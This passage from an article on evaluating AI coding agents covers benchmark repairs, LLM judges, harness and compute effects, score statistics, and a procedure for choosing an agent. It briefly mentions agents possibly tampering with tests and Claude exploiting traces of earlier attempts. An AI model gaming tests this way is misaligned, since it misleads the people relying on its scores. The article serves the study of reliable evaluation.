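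The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Across 19 combinations of model and harness, the rank correlation between the original and repaired versions was 0.958, and no combination moved more than three places. The largest gain, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), was 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Five tasks accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents solved each of these five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest combinations scored slightly lower on the repaired version, partly because some repairs made the tests stricter.

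Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old results remain valid. If the first number changes, testers must run the agents again because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old results remain valid. Regrading is possible because, from version 3.0, Terminal-Bench saves what the agent produced and grades it in a separate container, which also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

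Full reruns take a lot of compute. Claude Sonnet 5 alone used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run. Each new version also breaks the comparison with older scores, especially when maintainers remove tasks that every current model solves, which lowers the average even though no model got worse. Updating the benchmark also doesn't prevent developers from training on similar command-line tasks.

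### Testing more kinds of work

A company can fit its training to one kind of task more easily than to several. SWE Atlas therefore leaves out bug fixing. It has 124 tasks on answering questions about a codebase, 90 on writing tests and 70 on refactoring. The instructions for the first two kinds are deliberately incomplete, as a colleague's request might be.

To grade tests an agent has written, the grading software first runs them on working code, where they should pass. It then replaces that code with an empty version and runs the tests again, and this time they should fail. In one task, the empty version of a mail-handling function always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the user had already read, for which 0 is the right answer, so its tests passed on the empty version too.

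Each task also has a list of written criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model passed the project's tests on 60% to 80% of refactoring tasks, but the pass rate for meeting all the essential criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Models often left old code in place after writing its replacement, or updated only some of the files that used the old code. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, at 43.5%.

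The benchmark also gives some evidence against over-fitting. Every new version of Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.7 did better than the one before on all three kinds of work, in a sample of 30 tasks of each kind. If the models had been improving only at repairing reported bugs, these scores should have lagged. However, Raghavendra and colleagues expect that companies could over-fit to SWE Atlas too, for instance by training models on the wording of its criteria.

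### Grading by people or written criteria

Written criteria can cover qualities that tests miss, but a person or a model has to judge whether the work meets them. SWE Atlas uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge. It agreed closely with people on a sample of 200 judgements (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.88). When it graded the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria.

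Small errors on single criteria can still add up. Suppose an answer must meet ten criteria, and the judge wrongly marks each one as unmet 5% of the time. A perfect answer would fail 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If three judges decided each criterion by majority vote and made independent errors, the failure rate would fall to 7%. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Snorkel AI adopted a panel of models for this reason. The benefit is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

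Human review remains the standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow and, as METR's maintainer study showed, inconsistent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using tests where possible, language models for what tests can't capture, and people mainly to check the models' judgement. It also warns against trusting any score until someone has read the agents' attempts. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

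### What a score should come with

Even a well-graded score doesn't measure the model alone. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that current benchmarks mix the model's contribution with that of its harness. In their main example, Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. They work at Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents and would benefit if buyers focused more on everything around the model. But the range is real, and as large as the difference between some generations of models.

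Not all of that range reflects better engineering in the harness. The 58.0% score predates the repairs that raised Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by 12.1 points, and some harnesses may have been tuned to the benchmark. Time limits also affect scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's basic harness, but most of the gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long. Codex's advantage was mainly speed, which is useful, but the original score made it look more capable.

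Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model, in one harness, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some models begin a statistics task by installing a large set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the calculation themselves and need much less memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

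Missing tasks can affect scores as much. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the versions of the model, harness, environment and benchmark, along with at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. A useful report would also give the number of attempts, the time limit, the cost and the uncertainty. Here is an invented example: "Model M in harness H, version 2.3, solved 81.2% of all 500 tasks, averaged over five attempts per task, with a four-hour limit and a cost of $1.90 per attempt. The 95% margin of error is at most 3.4 points." Cost can decide between two agents with similar scores. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol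 and Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of each other, but Sol's run cost about 40% less.

### How large does a lead have to be?

Suppose two agents each have a true success rate of 80%, and testers give each one a separate random set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. At the 95% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, so the scores must be about 5 points (25 tasks) apart before testers can rule out chance. With 89 tasks, they would have to be about 12 points apart. Confirming a 2-point lead would take about 3,100 tasks for each agent.

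Testers can do better if both agents attempt the same tasks and they compare the results task by task. Tasks that both agents solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first agent solves, *c* the number that only the second solves, and *n* the total. The lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

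Suppose the agents solve 415 and 400 of the same 500 tasks, a lead of 3 points. Whether that lead is distinguishable from chance depends on how often their results differ:

| Tasks only the first solves | Tasks only the second solves | 95% margin on the 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 2.6 points |
| 55 | 40 | 3.8 points |
| 83 | 68 | 4.8 points |

In the first row, the lead is larger than the margin, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The last row is about what we'd expect if the two agents' results were unrelated, in which case comparing them task by task helps little. This method requires results for every task, which many companies don't publish. Stanford's AIMS lab has collected these results for 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified.

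In 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Averaging several runs removes much of that variation, but it can't correct for a set of tasks that happens to be easy. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, three attempts per task reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.0, but if it always solves the same 80% of tasks, repeats don't reduce the error at all.

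Published margins of error often don't make clear which error they cover. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4%, plus or minus 1.8 points. That margin probably describes variation between runs on the same 89 tasks. For predicting performance on other tasks of the same kind, the 95% margin could be as large as 7 points. These calculations don't protect against over-fitting, because a lead far too large to be due to chance can still come entirely from training on the test task.

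### How a team can choose an agent

A software team can test agents on its own work instead of trying to find out which model is best in general. That work is often private and always more relevant to the team than a public benchmark. The procedure below combines advice from Shayanfar and colleagues and from Anthropic with the statistics above.

1. Sample recent tasks. Pick about 40 completed changes at random from the projects where the agent will work. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks. Keep each request as the engineer received it, even if it was vague, along with the code as it was before the change. Make a note of changes that can't be tested, because leaving them out may make the test easier than the real work. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest also comparing the size and spread of these changes with those in public benchmarks, to see which published scores are relevant.

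2. Hide the checks. Decide what counts as success before running any agent, and confirm that the team's original solution passes. The checks shouldn't require names or details that the request leaves out. Remove later versions of the code from the project's history, since they contain the answer. Add a few requests for which the right response is to change nothing. If every agent fails a task every time, look for a fault in the task first.

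3. Repeat the runs. Give each agent at least three attempts at every task, in the harness the team would really use, with the same limits and a clean copy of the project each time. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage from traces of earlier attempts. Record the average success rate, the share of tasks solved every time (pass^3), the time and the cost.

4. Review the output. Ask engineers whether they would merge the patches that passed, without telling them which agent wrote each one, and record how long each review takes. Read some failed attempts too, and look closely at patches that are much larger or smaller than the original change.

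5. Compare the agents task by task. Forty tasks can reveal only large differences. If one agent solves eight tasks that the other fails, and fails two that the other solves, it leads by 15 points, but two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. When the results are close, cost and review time are better reasons to choose. Before relying on the winner's score, test it on a few tasks that played no part in the choice, because picking the top scorer favours a lucky one.

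6. Refresh the set. Replace tasks as the team's work changes and whenever new models might have seen the old ones. Tasks that the agent now solves every time can go into a separate set, which the team reruns after each update to check that nothing has got worse.

The main expense is people's time. Running three agents three times each on 40 tasks would cost about $700 for the 360 runs, at the $1.90 per task that GPT-5.4 averaged on two parts of SWE Atlas. Reviewing every patch for ten minutes would take up to 60 hours, so a team might review only one attempt per agent on each task, which would take at most 20 hours. Shayanfar and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their version of the procedure leads companies to choose better agents.
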